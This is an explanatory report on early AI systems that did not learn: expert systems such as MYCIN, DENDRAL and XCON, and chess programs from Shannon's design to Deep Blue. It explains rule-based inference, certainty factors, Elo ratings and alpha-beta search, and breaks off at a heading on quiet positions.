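# Early Expert Systems and Chess Programs That Did Not Learn, and What They Show About Non-Learning AI

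## What were these systems, and what does it mean that they did not learn?

Expert systems and chess programs were two of the best-known products of artificial intelligence research from the 1960s to the 1990s. An expert system gave advice in a narrow field, such as the treatment of infections, by applying rules that its builders had taken from human specialists. A chess program chose a move by calculating what could follow from each option. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Both kinds of program worked mainly by calculating from knowledge that people had supplied. They made little use of machine learning, the approach behind today's language models, in which a program gets its abilities by adjusting itself to fit data.

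MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began in 1972, is the standard example of an expert system. It advised doctors on bacterial infections, and its medical knowledge consisted of about 500 production rules, if-then statements that a program applies when their conditions hold. One rule printed in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* is that if an organism does not hold the Gram stain (a laboratory dye), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that it is a bacteroides. A medical expert would state such a rule in English and a programmer would turn it into code. During a consultation the doctor typed answers to the program's questions. In van Melle's sample session, about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood, the program lists four probable organisms and recommends one drug that covers all of them, with a dose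 based on his body weight.

The mathematician Claude Shannon proposed the basic design of a chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The computer would list its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on for a few moves, and score every position at the end of these lines. It would then play the move that left it best off against the best replies. The score came from a formula called the evaluation function. Shannon's version counted a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, subtracted half a point for each badly placed pawn, and added a tenth of a point for every move a side had available. Shannon admitted that the half and the tenth were rough personal estimates.

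A crude formula can still produce striking chess. *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), Shannon's popular account of the same idea, shows a position in which the machine would give up a rook, then its queen, and then checkmate with a knight. Amateurs often miss combinations of this type, but the machine would find this one quickly because it takes only three moves, a length it can calculate in full.

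### Three sources of competence

Nobody had to write that sacrifice into the program. Shannon's formula heavily penalizes the loss of a queen, but the program would still play the move because it had calculated as far as the mate. A machine can get an ability in three ways. People can write it in, as they did with MYCIN's rules and the value of a queen. This is usually called hand-coded knowledge. The machine can compute it when needed, by searching through possibilities. Or the machine can fit it to data, by changing its own numbers or rules until they agree better with a set of examples or with the results of games it has played.

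In this report, "learning" means only fitting to data or experience. A non-learning system is a program built with little or no such fitting. People wrote its knowledge, or the machine computed it from fixed rules.

For some simple tasks, written knowledge is enough. In 1914 the Spanish inventor Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, because an explicit set of rules covers that ending. Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, is simpler still. Shannon described an exact arithmetic test that shows whether a Nim position is won or lost, so a machine only has to test the position after each possible move and never has to look further ahead. Westinghouse built such a machine and showed it at the New York World's Fair.

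Full chess has no such test, and search alone cannot replace one. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and a game of 40 moves by each side, which gives some 10^120 possible continuations from the starting position. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The opposite extreme, a program with judgment so good that it would hardly need to search, is just as far out of reach. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) recalls the master Richard Réti's joke that he saw only one move ahead, the best one. Real chess programs fell between these extremes, combining a modest amount of written knowledge with a great deal of search.

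Expert systems also varied in how much they relied on search and rules. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds, was built around a search through possible molecular structures, whereas MYCIN, as the AI pioneer Allen Newell observed, was purely rule-based.

Search is easy to confuse with learning because both can give a machine knowledge that no person put there. In the ending of king and queen against king and rook, for example, chess players took for granted that the defending rook must stay close to its king. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, used a computer to work out the correct play for every position of this ending and found that the rook could often run away and hold out for as many as 31 moves. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne in 1978 to win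 with the queen against this defence. The rules allowed Browne 50 moves to capture the rook. He failed at the first attempt, studied the ending at length, and on the second attempt took the rook on the fiftieth move. The machine's defence was new to human players, but it counts as computation and not learning because the computer derived it from the rules of chess by exhaustive calculation, without using examples or past games.

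Before anyone had a working chess program, Shannon wrote that "the chief weakness is that the machine will not learn by mistakes." Such a machine always makes the same move in the same position, so an opponent who had beaten it once could keep winning by repeating the game. Shannon proposed letting the machine choose at random between moves with nearly equal scores and storing a few hundred standard openings for variety, but neither measure would let it learn from a loss. Shannon also considered a higher-level program that would change the numbers in the evaluation function according to the results of play, but judged the methods then under consideration not very practical, so a person had to rewrite the program to improve it.

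MYCIN improved in the same way. When its builders talked of experts "teaching" the system, they meant that a specialist who noticed a mistake would add or correct a rule.

The knowledge in these programs came from people, who had learned it over a career or over centuries of play. Shannon pointed out that the maxims of chess are generalizations from many games, and wrote that a programmer would have to draw on the experience of masters to set the weights, the numbers that fix how much each feature of a position counts. Much the same holds for a rule about bacteria. The programs are called "non-learning" because they received this knowledge in finished form and did no learning themselves.

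The label is also a matter of degree. Hsu and colleagues wrote that Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, "remembers everything but learns nothing", although in the same article they described how they had automatically tuned its evaluation function to fit 900 master games.

### The Elo scale

Shannon chose chess partly because games against people would give a clear measure of a machine's ability. Medical advice has no common measure like the Elo rating, a number for chess players' strength that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for the United States Chess Federation and that the World Chess Federation, FIDE, later adopted.

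A rating means something only in comparison with another rating. The scale turns the difference between two players into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a player with a lead of D points, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With no lead, the power of ten equals 1 and the expected score is 0.5. With a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, the power of ten is about 0.316, and the expected score is 1 divided by 1.316, or 0.76. Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 76 points. That could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws, because the formula does not separate wins from draws. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

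The choice of 400 in the formula is partly arbitrary. The American federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of players. According to the course notes in the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), Elo kept that width and set it to correspond to an expected score of roughly 75 per cent. FIDE works from a printed table that differs slightly from the formula. The table in its rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) also gives 0.76 for leads of 198 to 206 points, but it gives 0.92 for a lead of 400, where the formula gives 0.91.

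After each game, FIDE changes a player's rating by the actual score minus the expected score, multiplied by a fixed factor. The factor is 10 for players who have ever reached 2400. Such a player gains 2.4 points for beating someone rated 200 points lower and loses 7.6 for losing to the same opponent.

The title regulations of FIDE (2024) require a rating of 2400 for an international master and 2500 for a grandmaster, along with strong results in qualifying tournaments. "Master" alone usually means a rating of 2200. Hsu and colleagues put the average tournament player, the typical serious club player, at around 1500. The right-hand column below uses the formula to show how each level would fare against a grandmaster rated exactly 2500.

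| Level | Rating | Expected score per game against a 2500 player |
|---|---|---|
| Average tournament player | about 1500 | 0.003 |
| Expert | 2000 | 0.05 |
| Master | 2200 | 0.15 |
| International master | 2400 | 0.36 |
| Grandmaster | 2500 | 0.50 |
| Bobby Fischer, world champion 1972–75, at peak | 2785 | 0.84 |
| Garry Kasparov, world champion 1985–2000, at peak | 2851 | 0.88 |
| Magnus Carlsen, world champion 2013–23, at peak | 2882 | 0.90 |

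The gaps in strength between chess levels are larger than they may look. A master is much stronger than almost everyone at a chess club, but should still score only about 15 points in 100 games against an ordinary grandmaster.

Chess machines often played too few games for an established rating, so their makers also quoted performance ratings. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected score would equal their actual score. Someone who scores 76 per cent against opponents with an average rating of 2400 has a performance rating of about 2600.

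American and FIDE ratings have drifted apart, as Regan notes, and the machines of the 1980s mostly earned American ones, so a gap of a few dozen points between ratings from different lists means little. Short matches also measure strength badly. A player rated 100 points higher than the opponent is expected to score 3.8 in a six-game match, against 3 if the two were equal, and one unlucky game is enough to hide the difference.

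### From Turing to Deep Blue

Around 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing devised a simple chess program and worked out its moves by hand, while Shannon published the design that most later programs followed. No program could follow the rules of chess until 1958, and eight more years passed before MacHack-6, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, played as well as an average tournament player. Expert systems began in the same period. As *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* recounts, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started DENDRAL in the mid-1960s, and MYCIN drew on the lessons of that project in the 1970s. In chess, a program from Northwestern University passed a rating of 2000 in 1979, and Belle, which Thompson and a colleague had built at Bell Laboratories, passed 2200, the American threshold for master, in 1983. Deep Thought,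 built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game in 1988. Several of the students then moved to IBM, where the project grew into Deep Blue. Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997, with two wins, one loss and three draws.

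## How did an expert system turn written rules into expert advice?

A single MYCIN rule establishes very little. The rule about bacteroides, for example, provides at most moderate evidence for one bacterium. To reach a prescription, the program had to find the rules relevant to a particular patient, get the facts those rules required, and weigh conclusions that often pointed to different organisms. The inference engine, the part of the program that did this, contained no medical knowledge.

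The knowledge base contained all of the system's medical knowledge. Besides the rules, it held about 1,000 facts in tables and a list of 120 organisms, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the builders' retrospective. The tables gave definitions, such as which parts of the body are normally sterile or how each genus of bacteria stains, while the rules expressed medical judgments. The builders wanted every rule to make sense alone, so that a specialist could change one without affecting the others.

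### From a goal to a question

MYCIN began as Edward Shortliffe's doctoral project. Each consultation was an attempt to apply one top-level rule to one patient. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives this rule, which has two conditions: some organism requires therapy, and the program has considered other organisms that might be present but have not grown in any culture. If both hold, the program lists the drugs that might work and picks the best. Otherwise, it reports that the patient needs no treatment.

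To settle the first condition, the engine looked up the rules whose conclusions bore on it. Under one of these rules, an organism associated with significant disease requires therapy. The engine then had to determine whether this organism was significant, and five more rules bore on that question. According to one of the five, an organism from a normally sterile site is probably significant. No rule could determine where the sample came from, so the program asked the doctor. If the doctor typed "blood", the program found in a table that blood is normally sterile and passed the result back through the rules to the first condition.

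Programmers call this backward chaining, because it runs from the goal back to the facts. Forward chaining starts from the facts and draws whatever conclusions follow. Backward chaining suited a consultation because the program asked only for facts it needed to test a rule. If one condition of a rule failed, the engine dropped the rule and skipped any questions needed only for its remaining conditions.

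The engine first prompted the doctor for laboratory results and tried to deduce them from its rules only if the doctor did not have them. For matters of judgment, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it applied its rules first and prompted the doctor only if they failed. A doctor who was unsure could attach a number from −10 to 10 to an answer, or type "unknown". If the doctor typed "unknown", the engine skipped the rules that depended on that answer and used the rest.

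Even so, the method could lead the engine to do obviously pointless work. If a rule mentioned pregnancy in its last condition, the engine would work through the earlier conditions for a male patient before reaching it. The builders fixed this by making the program check whether any condition of a rule was already known to be false before it started on the first. They also added a rule that male patients are not pregnant, which fired as soon as the doctor entered the patient's sex.

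### Certainty factors

Most medical rules hold only some of the time, so the engine tried every relevant rule and combined the evidence instead of stopping at the first rule that succeeded. It did this using certainty factors, numbers from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). The specialist who supplied a rule gave it a certainty factor, and each fact about the patient had one too.

In Shortliffe's example, if an organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, a rule gives 0.8 support to the conclusion that it belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. The stain is certain (1.0), the shape fairly sure (0.8) and the need for oxygen less sure (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest of these values, 0.6, as its confidence in the whole set of conditions and multiplied it by the rule's 0.8, which gave the conclusion a value of 0.48. MYCIN treated a condition with a value of 0.2 or less as false,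 which saved the doctor from answering questions that could hardly affect the result.

When two rules supported the same conclusion with values a and b, the combined value was

a + b(1 − a)

For 0.6 and 0.4, this gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule leaves a gap of 0.4 between its value and certainty, and the second closes 40 per cent of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never passes 1.

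It is tempting to read 0.76 as a 76 per cent chance that the patient has the organism, but that is wrong. The number in a rule stood for how much the evidence should raise belief, not for how high belief should end up. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives the nearest translation into probabilities. If P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence and P(h|e) the probability after it, the certainty factor is roughly

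(P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

Evidence has a factor of 0.6 whether it raises a probability from 10 to 64 per cent or from 50 to 80 per cent, so a reader cannot tell from the factor alone which change occurred.

In one exchange that van Melle prints, MYCIN lists the possible identities of a single organism as E. coli (0.74), bacteroides (0.7), klebsiella (0.4) and several others. These numbers are certainty factors, and the legible ones add up to almost 2.5. Probabilities could not have added up to more than 1, because an organism has only one identity. Shortliffe had written that the certainty factors for rival identities could not total more than 1 either, but in this exchange they evidently did.

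The factors also mixed likelihood with danger. A specialist might give a rule a high number because the infection was probable, or because missing it could kill the patient. The builders came to think of the numbers as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes how the group first turned to probability theory and only gradually rejected a purely probabilistic reading. Proper probabilities, with separate figures for the harm from each outcome, would have required far more numbers than the specialists were willing or able to supply.

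This shortcut could overstate the support for a hypothesis. The combining formula treated each rule as separate evidence, but a fever and a high white cell count are partly signs of the same thing, and the program could count them twice. Enough weak rules could also make any hypothesis look nearly certain, since thirteen rules worth 0.3 each give a total of 0.99. The people writing the rules had to watch for overlaps and lower the numbers by hand.

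None of this did much harm in MYCIN's own field, because the program needed only to sort organisms into rough groups and treat for the leading ones. The exact ranking within a group meant little. Specialists never needed more than four or five levels of strength, and tests showed that the difference between 0.7 and 0.8 on a rule hardly mattered. Heckerman and Shortliffe's *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* later described the model's theoretical and practical limits and recommended belief networks, which do a similar job but rest on probability theory.

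### Choosing the drugs

In the first day or two of a severe infection, the laboratory usually cannot identify the organism, so the doctor has to treat for several at once. MYCIN likewise listed organisms that were either likely or too dangerous to leave out, then looked for drugs that would cover them. One rule lists five drugs for bacteroides, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99, erythromycin at 0.57 and two others below 0.3. Other rules excluded certain drugs, such as clindamycin and erythromycin if the patient had meningitis.

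The last step was to find a good combination of drugs for the whole list. This meant comparing many possible sets, which was awkward to express in if-then rules, so the programmers wrote special procedures instead. Newell's description of MYCIN as purely rule-based is therefore not quite accurate for the prescription step.

### Getting the rules out of the specialists

According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, Feigenbaum called the work of building such systems "knowledge engineering", adapting a phrase of the British researcher Donald Michie. A knowledge engineer learned enough of the subject to ask the specialist sensible questions, then turned the answers into rules for the program.

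*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's builders, shows a user entering a rule. The user types, in near-English, that if an organism is a Gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. The program prompts the user for a certainty on a scale of 1 to 10, and the user types 9. It then prints the rule in its own format for the user to approve. The general rule for identifying bacteroides, which omits the conditions about the blood and gut, had a strength of only 0.6.

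Typing in a rule was easier than getting it right. After each change, the engineer reran old cases to see whether anything had broken. The specialist then tried new cases until the program made a mistake, and the two repeated the process. First versions of rules were often too general, and specialists found the errors much more easily in a particular case than in the abstract. People could not choose a certainty factor without seeing the factors for similar rules, and sometimes they had to know how the engine would use it, although the builders had hoped that a specialist could write a rule without looking at the others or understanding the engine. Michie estimated that one system grew by about two finished rules a week, a rate that Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, thought comparable to MYCIN's. This slowness became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

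### How good was the advice?

In two early studies, specialists reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 cases of bacterial infection of the blood, and both times they approved of about 75 per cent of it. The builders found this hard to interpret. *The Problem of Evaluation* explains that the reviewers knew they were judging a computer and may have been stricter as a result. No one knew what score a human expert would have got, either.

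The third study, which Yu, Fagan and colleagues reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in 1979, dealt with both problems. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow in the field, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions in random order. They did not know who had written which, or that one prescriber was a program.

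| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow in infectious diseases | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

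MYCIN ranked first with 52 acceptable ratings, but the best specialist received 50, so it is safer to say that MYCIN performed at the specialists' level. It also prescribed sparingly. Like MYCIN, the doctors who had treated the patients never missed a cause, but they did this by giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough.

MYCIN's score of 65 per cent is better than it sounds, because the judges often disagreed with each other. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin. Four of the judges had chosen the same drug, while the other four wanted a second drug with it and marked the program's choice unacceptable. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports a later analysis, which found that any two judges would disagree about a prescription roughly four times in ten. When the same analysis scored the judges' own treatments by their colleagues'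 ratings, the judges averaged about 70 per cent and half of them did better than MYCIN, though seeing the list of ten prescriptions before choosing their own may have helped them.

The study used only ten cases and tested only part of a doctor's work. MYCIN worked from summaries that people had prepared, and nobody measured whether patients would have done better with its advice. The study is still good evidence that a program whose medical knowledge was written by hand matched specialists at choosing drugs for a written case, in a field where doctors often err.

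### Why hospitals never used it

The group had planned from the start to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but it never did, and in 1978 it stopped work on the infectious disease knowledge base. *Major Lessons from This Work* openly discusses the reasons and does not list bad advice among them.

A consultation required doctors to type answers to 50 or 60 questions, and few wanted to type anything. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building, but the project had not connected them. Doctors who thought one fact was decisive could not enter it until the program prompted them for it. Phoning a specialist was quicker. The program also covered only blood infections and meningitis, and it ran on expensive machines found in computer science laboratories but not in hospitals.

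Other obstacles to MYCIN's adoption were less technical. Doctors remained legally responsible for the treatment, so they wanted to understand the reasons for it. This is why the builders put so much work into having MYCIN explain its conclusions. Many doctors disliked asking a machine for help. Physicians at a teaching hospital like Stanford's perhaps needed MYCIN least, and the builders rarely met the community doctors who might have needed it more. Funding for the medical side ended after three years, while funding for the computer science continued. The builders had assumed that if a program solved an important problem well enough, other people would get it adopted, an assumption they later called naive.

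### Building an answer instead of picking one

R1, a program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the Digital Equipment Corporation, entered daily use configuring computers. Digital sold its VAX machines as long lists of separate parts. Before a machine could leave the factory, someone had to check that the order was complete, add any missing parts, and decide which cabinet each part went in and how to connect the parts.

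R1 worked forward from the customer's order. It found a rule whose conditions matched the parts and the layout so far, carried out that step, and looked for the next match. The rules split the job into stages, from checking the order to laying the cables, and were specific enough that the program seldom had to undo a step. MYCIN's backward chaining would have suited this job poorly because it needs a list of possible answers to test, such as MYCIN's 120 organisms, and nobody could list every possible layout of a computer in advance. MYCIN's builders found that their engine suited diagnosis and classification but not construction or planning.

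McDermott reported a trial on 50 orders in late 1979, in which Digital's experts checked the results and found about a dozen errors in the program's knowledge. After corrections, the company began using it in 1980 and later renamed it XCON. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, with a reported accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent, though Digital had to keep revising the rules as its products changed. XCON had some advantages over MYCIN. The order already existed as a list of parts, so nobody had to answer a series of questions, and a missing cable was a less serious mistake than giving a patient the wrong drug.

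DENDRAL, the oldest of the three, had a harder search. A chemist gave it the formula of an unknown compound and its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the fragments formed when an instrument breaks up the compound's molecules. A formula can fit many structures; four carbon atoms, ten hydrogens and an oxygen can form seven stable molecules, and larger compounds can have millions of possible structures. DENDRAL used chemical knowledge to rule out whole families of structures, generated the remaining candidates, and predicted the spectrum each should produce. It then ranked them by how well the predicted spectrum matched the real one.

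DENDRAL resembled a chess program more than MYCIN did, because it constructed possibilities that no one had listed. Its knowledge of chemistry mainly kept the search small. Chemists and programmers supplied most of this knowledge, although a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, derived some rules from examples.

Much of DENDRAL's knowledge was originally written into its program code. Even the atomic weight of carbon was stored inside a function, which someone had to edit whenever a new element or isotope came up. That experience persuaded the Stanford group to keep knowledge separate from reasoning in MYCIN.

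### Feigenbaum's knowledge principle

These programs reasoned in quite different ways, and all of them performed well. Feigenbaum concluded in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) that a program's power comes mainly from its specific knowledge of its field, and only secondarily from its method of inference. He argued that programs should be "knowledge-rich" even if they are "methods-poor".

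General problem-solving programs had proved too weak for demanding practical work. Feigenbaum observed that people, the best general problem solvers known, are also unimpressive outside the areas in which they have specialized. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra or mass spectra, which suggests that expertise consists largely of knowledge of a particular subject rather than general skill in reasoning.

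MYCIN fits this account well. Its builders were somewhat surprised that a method as simple as backward chaining was enough for expert performance. Buchanan wrote that almost any uniform way of encoding the knowledge would have worked. Yu and colleagues thought the program's high score came mostly from the contents of its knowledge base. They described it as more detailed on meningitis than most physicians' knowledge and more up to date than any textbook. It also included subtle clues, such as a week of headaches before admission, which can point to tuberculosis.

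EMYCIN, which was MYCIN's engine without the medical knowledge, came closest to an experimental test of Feigenbaum's principle. With new rules, the same engine gave advice on lung function tests, electronics and tax. Changing the knowledge while keeping the method changed the field of expertise, as the principle would predict.

But all of those successes were on problems roughly like MYCIN's, in which the program gathers evidence for and against a fixed set of answers. For tasks that needed tight control over the order of steps, the group abandoned the engine and built something else. So adding knowledge was enough only when the method suited the task. It is also not always possible to tell method from knowledge. Buchanan noted that in MACSYMA, a program for symbolic mathematics, virtually all the knowledge was in the methods.

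## How does a chess program choose a move without having learned anything?

A basic chess program contains far less written knowledge than MYCIN did. Its programmer supplies the rules of the game and a formula for scoring positions, and a search procedure uses them to choose a move. Even the chess chip in Deep Blue followed this design, with a move generator, an evaluation function and a search control (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001, *Deep Blue*).

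The move generator lists the legal moves. In Shannon's design, the board is a row of 64 numbers, one for each square. An empty square is 0, White's pieces are 1 to 6, and Black's are −1 to −6. To list a bishop's moves, the program steps along each diagonal, adds every empty square it reaches, and stops at the first piece, which the bishop can capture if it belongs to the opponent. The program then tries each move on the list and discards any that would leave its own king in check. Choosing among the remaining moves at random produces legal but poor chess. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and generally gave checkmate in four or five moves.

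### Scoring a position

To prefer one move to another, the program needs the evaluation function. Nearly all the chess programs of the period used a linear one:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, something the program can count on the board, usually as White's count minus Black's. Each w is that feature's weight in points. "Linear" means the program multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, so an extra pawn is worth the same whatever the other features are.

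A person can score a simple position by hand with Shannon's formula. Chess players name squares by a letter from a to h, counting from White's left, and a number from 1 to 8, counting from White's side. Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a bishop on e6 and pawns on a6, f7, g7 and h7. The pawn on a6 is isolated because Black has no pawn on the neighbouring file to protect it.

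| Feature | White | Black | Difference | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | 1 | 0 | +1 | 5 | +5.0 |
| Bishops and knights | 0 | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3.0 |
| Pawns | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Isolated pawns | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Available moves | 20 | 18 | +2 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Total | | | | | +1.7 |

The formula puts White ahead by a little less than two pawns. But if it is White's turn, White can move the rook to d8, which is checkmate because Black's own pawns block the king's escape and the bishop cannot capture the rook or block the check.

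A programmer could add a feature for kings trapped behind their own pawns, but it is easier to have the program try the move and see what happens. Shannon deliberately reserved the evaluation function for advantages likely to last, such as extra material or sound pawns. He left out most violent tactics because looking ahead would handle them better.

### Minimax

A program that looked only one move ahead would find that checkmate, but it would also capture any piece within reach, even a protected one. It has to consider the opponent's replies too. In the example below, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The numbers are the scores of the nine resulting positions from White's point of view.

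| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 6 | 3 |
| B | 5, 1, 8 | 1 |
| C | 2, 7, 9 | 2 |

Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the smallest number in its row. White should play A, which guarantees at least 3. Move C could lead to a 9, but only if Black blunders.

This procedure is called minimax. For a longer search, the program scores the final positions and works back, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is. Programmers call the branching lines of play a tree and the final positions its leaves. The program follows one line to its end, backs up a step, and tries the next move, so it needs to store only the current line and the best results so far, not the whole tree. Shannon estimated that a search three moves deep for each side would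 need only about 3,000 bits of working memory.

### Alpha-beta search

Time is a much bigger problem than memory, but the program can save most of that time. Suppose it has found that move A in the example is worth 3 and goes on to B. Black's first reply scores 5 and the second scores 1. Black can now hold White to 1, so B is worth 1 at most. The third reply can't raise that value, so the program abandons B without scoring it. Black's first reply to C scores 2, which is already below 3, so the program skips the 7 and the 9. It arrives at the same move with the same value after scoring six positions instead of nine.

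This is alpha-beta search. A version simplified from the one in Marsland (1991), *Computer Chess and Search*, fits in a few lines:

```
function search(position, depth, alpha, beta)
    if depth = 0 or there are no legal moves
        return evaluate(position)
    for each legal move
        next = position after the move
        score = −search(next, depth − 1, −beta, −alpha)
        if score ≥ beta
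            return score        (cut-off: skip the other moves)
        if score > alpha
            alpha = score
    return alpha
```

Here the evaluation function scores a position from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. A good score for one player is an equally bad one for the other, so the minus signs let the same few lines of code handle both. Alpha is the score the player to move has already secured. Beta is the highest score the opponent will allow, because the opponent can avoid anything higher. The search starts with alpha at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity.

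In the example, alpha rises to 3 after move A. When the function calls itself for move B, it is Black's turn, so the alpha of 3 becomes a beta of −3. The reply that scores 1 for White scores −1 for Black. Since −1 is greater than −3, the function returns immediately.

Newell and two colleagues described this kind of pruning in 1958, though Marsland notes that others trace the idea to John McCarthy's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Even with this pruning, an alpha-beta search to a given depth always finds a move of the same value as a full minimax search would.

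### The arithmetic of depth

How much alpha-beta saves depends on the order the program looks at the moves in. If it had looked at B first, then C, then A, it would have had to score all nine positions. In the best order, with A first and Black's strongest reply to B first, it needs to score only five. It must check all three replies to A to be sure that A is worth 3, but one good reply is enough to reject each of B and C.

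The same reasoning works at any depth. If every position has W moves and the search goes D plies deep, minimax has to score W^D leaves. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta scores

W^(D/2 rounded up) + W^(D/2 rounded down) − 1

For the small tree this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Marsland credits Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore with the most elegant proof of the formula, from 1975. Hsu and colleagues put the number of moves in a typical chess position at about 38, which gives the following figures.

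| Plies | Leaves in a full minimax search | Leaves for alpha-beta with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,444 | 75 |
| 4 | 2,085,136 | 2,887 |
| 6 | 3.0 billion | 109,743 |
| 7 | 114 billion | 2,140,007 |
| 8 | 4.3 trillion | 4,170,271 |

At six plies, alpha-beta scores 38³ + 38³ − 1 positions. A machine that scored 100,000 positions a second, about the speed of the best machines in 1986, would need more than eight hours for the full search and about one second for alpha-beta.

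Each further ply multiplies the work of a full minimax search by 38. With alpha-beta and perfect move ordering, the work grows by a factor of about six per ply on average, the square root of 38, though going from six plies to seven multiplies it by almost 20 and going from seven to eight only doubles it. Any two further plies together multiply it by about 38, so alpha-beta at its best can look roughly twice as far ahead as minimax for the same effort.

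No program can have perfect ordering, since a program that could always put the best move first would not need to search. In *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, Pearl analyzed the case where the scores at the leaves are random, so the program has no information about which move to try first. With 38 moves per position, his formula shows the search growing by an average factor of about 13.7 per ply. Alpha-beta is still well worth using in that case, but good ordering can more than halve the growth per ply.

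### Putting the best moves first

Some ordering rules come from general chess knowledge. A capture is often the way to punish a bad move, so many programs look at captures first. Other rules use results from earlier in the search. A move that has just refuted one line may refute the next one too, so the program tries it early wherever it is legal. Programmers call such a move a killer. With Jonathan Schaeffer's history heuristic, the program counts, for every pair of squares, how often a move from the first to the second has turned out best or caused a cut-off anywhere in the tree. It then tries the most successful moves first.

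A shallow search is another good source of hints. In iterative deepening, the program searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two plies, then three, until its time runs out. Each round starts with the best line from the round before. If every ply multiplies the work by six, all the earlier rounds together take only a fifth as much work as the last. Marsland reports that early experimenters were surprised to find that the whole series often took less time than a single search to the final depth, because the better ordering saved more time than the repetition added. Iterative deepening also suits tournament chess, which is played against a clock, because the program always has a move ready.

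Iterative deepening works well only if the program saves its results in a transposition table, a large store of positions it has already searched. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. For example, White might advance the pawn on the left edge of the board and then the one on the right edge, or the reverse, and reach the same position if Black's replies are the same. Without the table, the program would search everything that follows twice.

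The program needs a fast way to look up a position. Marsland describes the usual method, which Albert Zobrist proposed in 1970. There are 12 kinds of piece, counting White's and Black's separately, and 64 squares, so the programmer prepares 768 random numbers, one for each kind of piece on each square. The program combines the numbers for all the pieces on the board using an operation called exclusive-or, and uses the result to find where in the table to look. Applying the same number a second time cancels it. When a knight moves, the program can therefore remove the number for its old square and add the one for its new square without going through the rest of the board.

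Each entry holds the best move found, its score, and the depth of the search that produced it. It also records whether the score is exact or only a limit, since a cut-off can show that a move is worth at most 1, for example, without showing its exact value. If the earlier search was deep enough, the program can often use the stored score instead of searching the position again. If the earlier search was too shallow, the program still tries the stored move first.

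These methods brought real programs close to the ideal. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello on 20 positions each. In deeply searched positions where a cut-off was possible, the first move tried produced it more than 90 per cent of the time. The paper also gives earlier measurements of chess machines, which had searched between 1.2 and 2.2 times the supposed minimum.

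The question mark in the title is justified, however, because the usual minimum assumes that the program sticks with the first move that causes a cut-off. Another move might cause a cut-off with much less work, for instance by giving a series of checks that leave the opponent few legal replies. The true minimum is therefore smaller, although finding it would take far too long. Measurements at odd depths also make a program look more efficient than it is, because going from an even depth to an odd one mostly adds positions where the program has to examine every move regardless of order.

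### Quiet positions and the horizon

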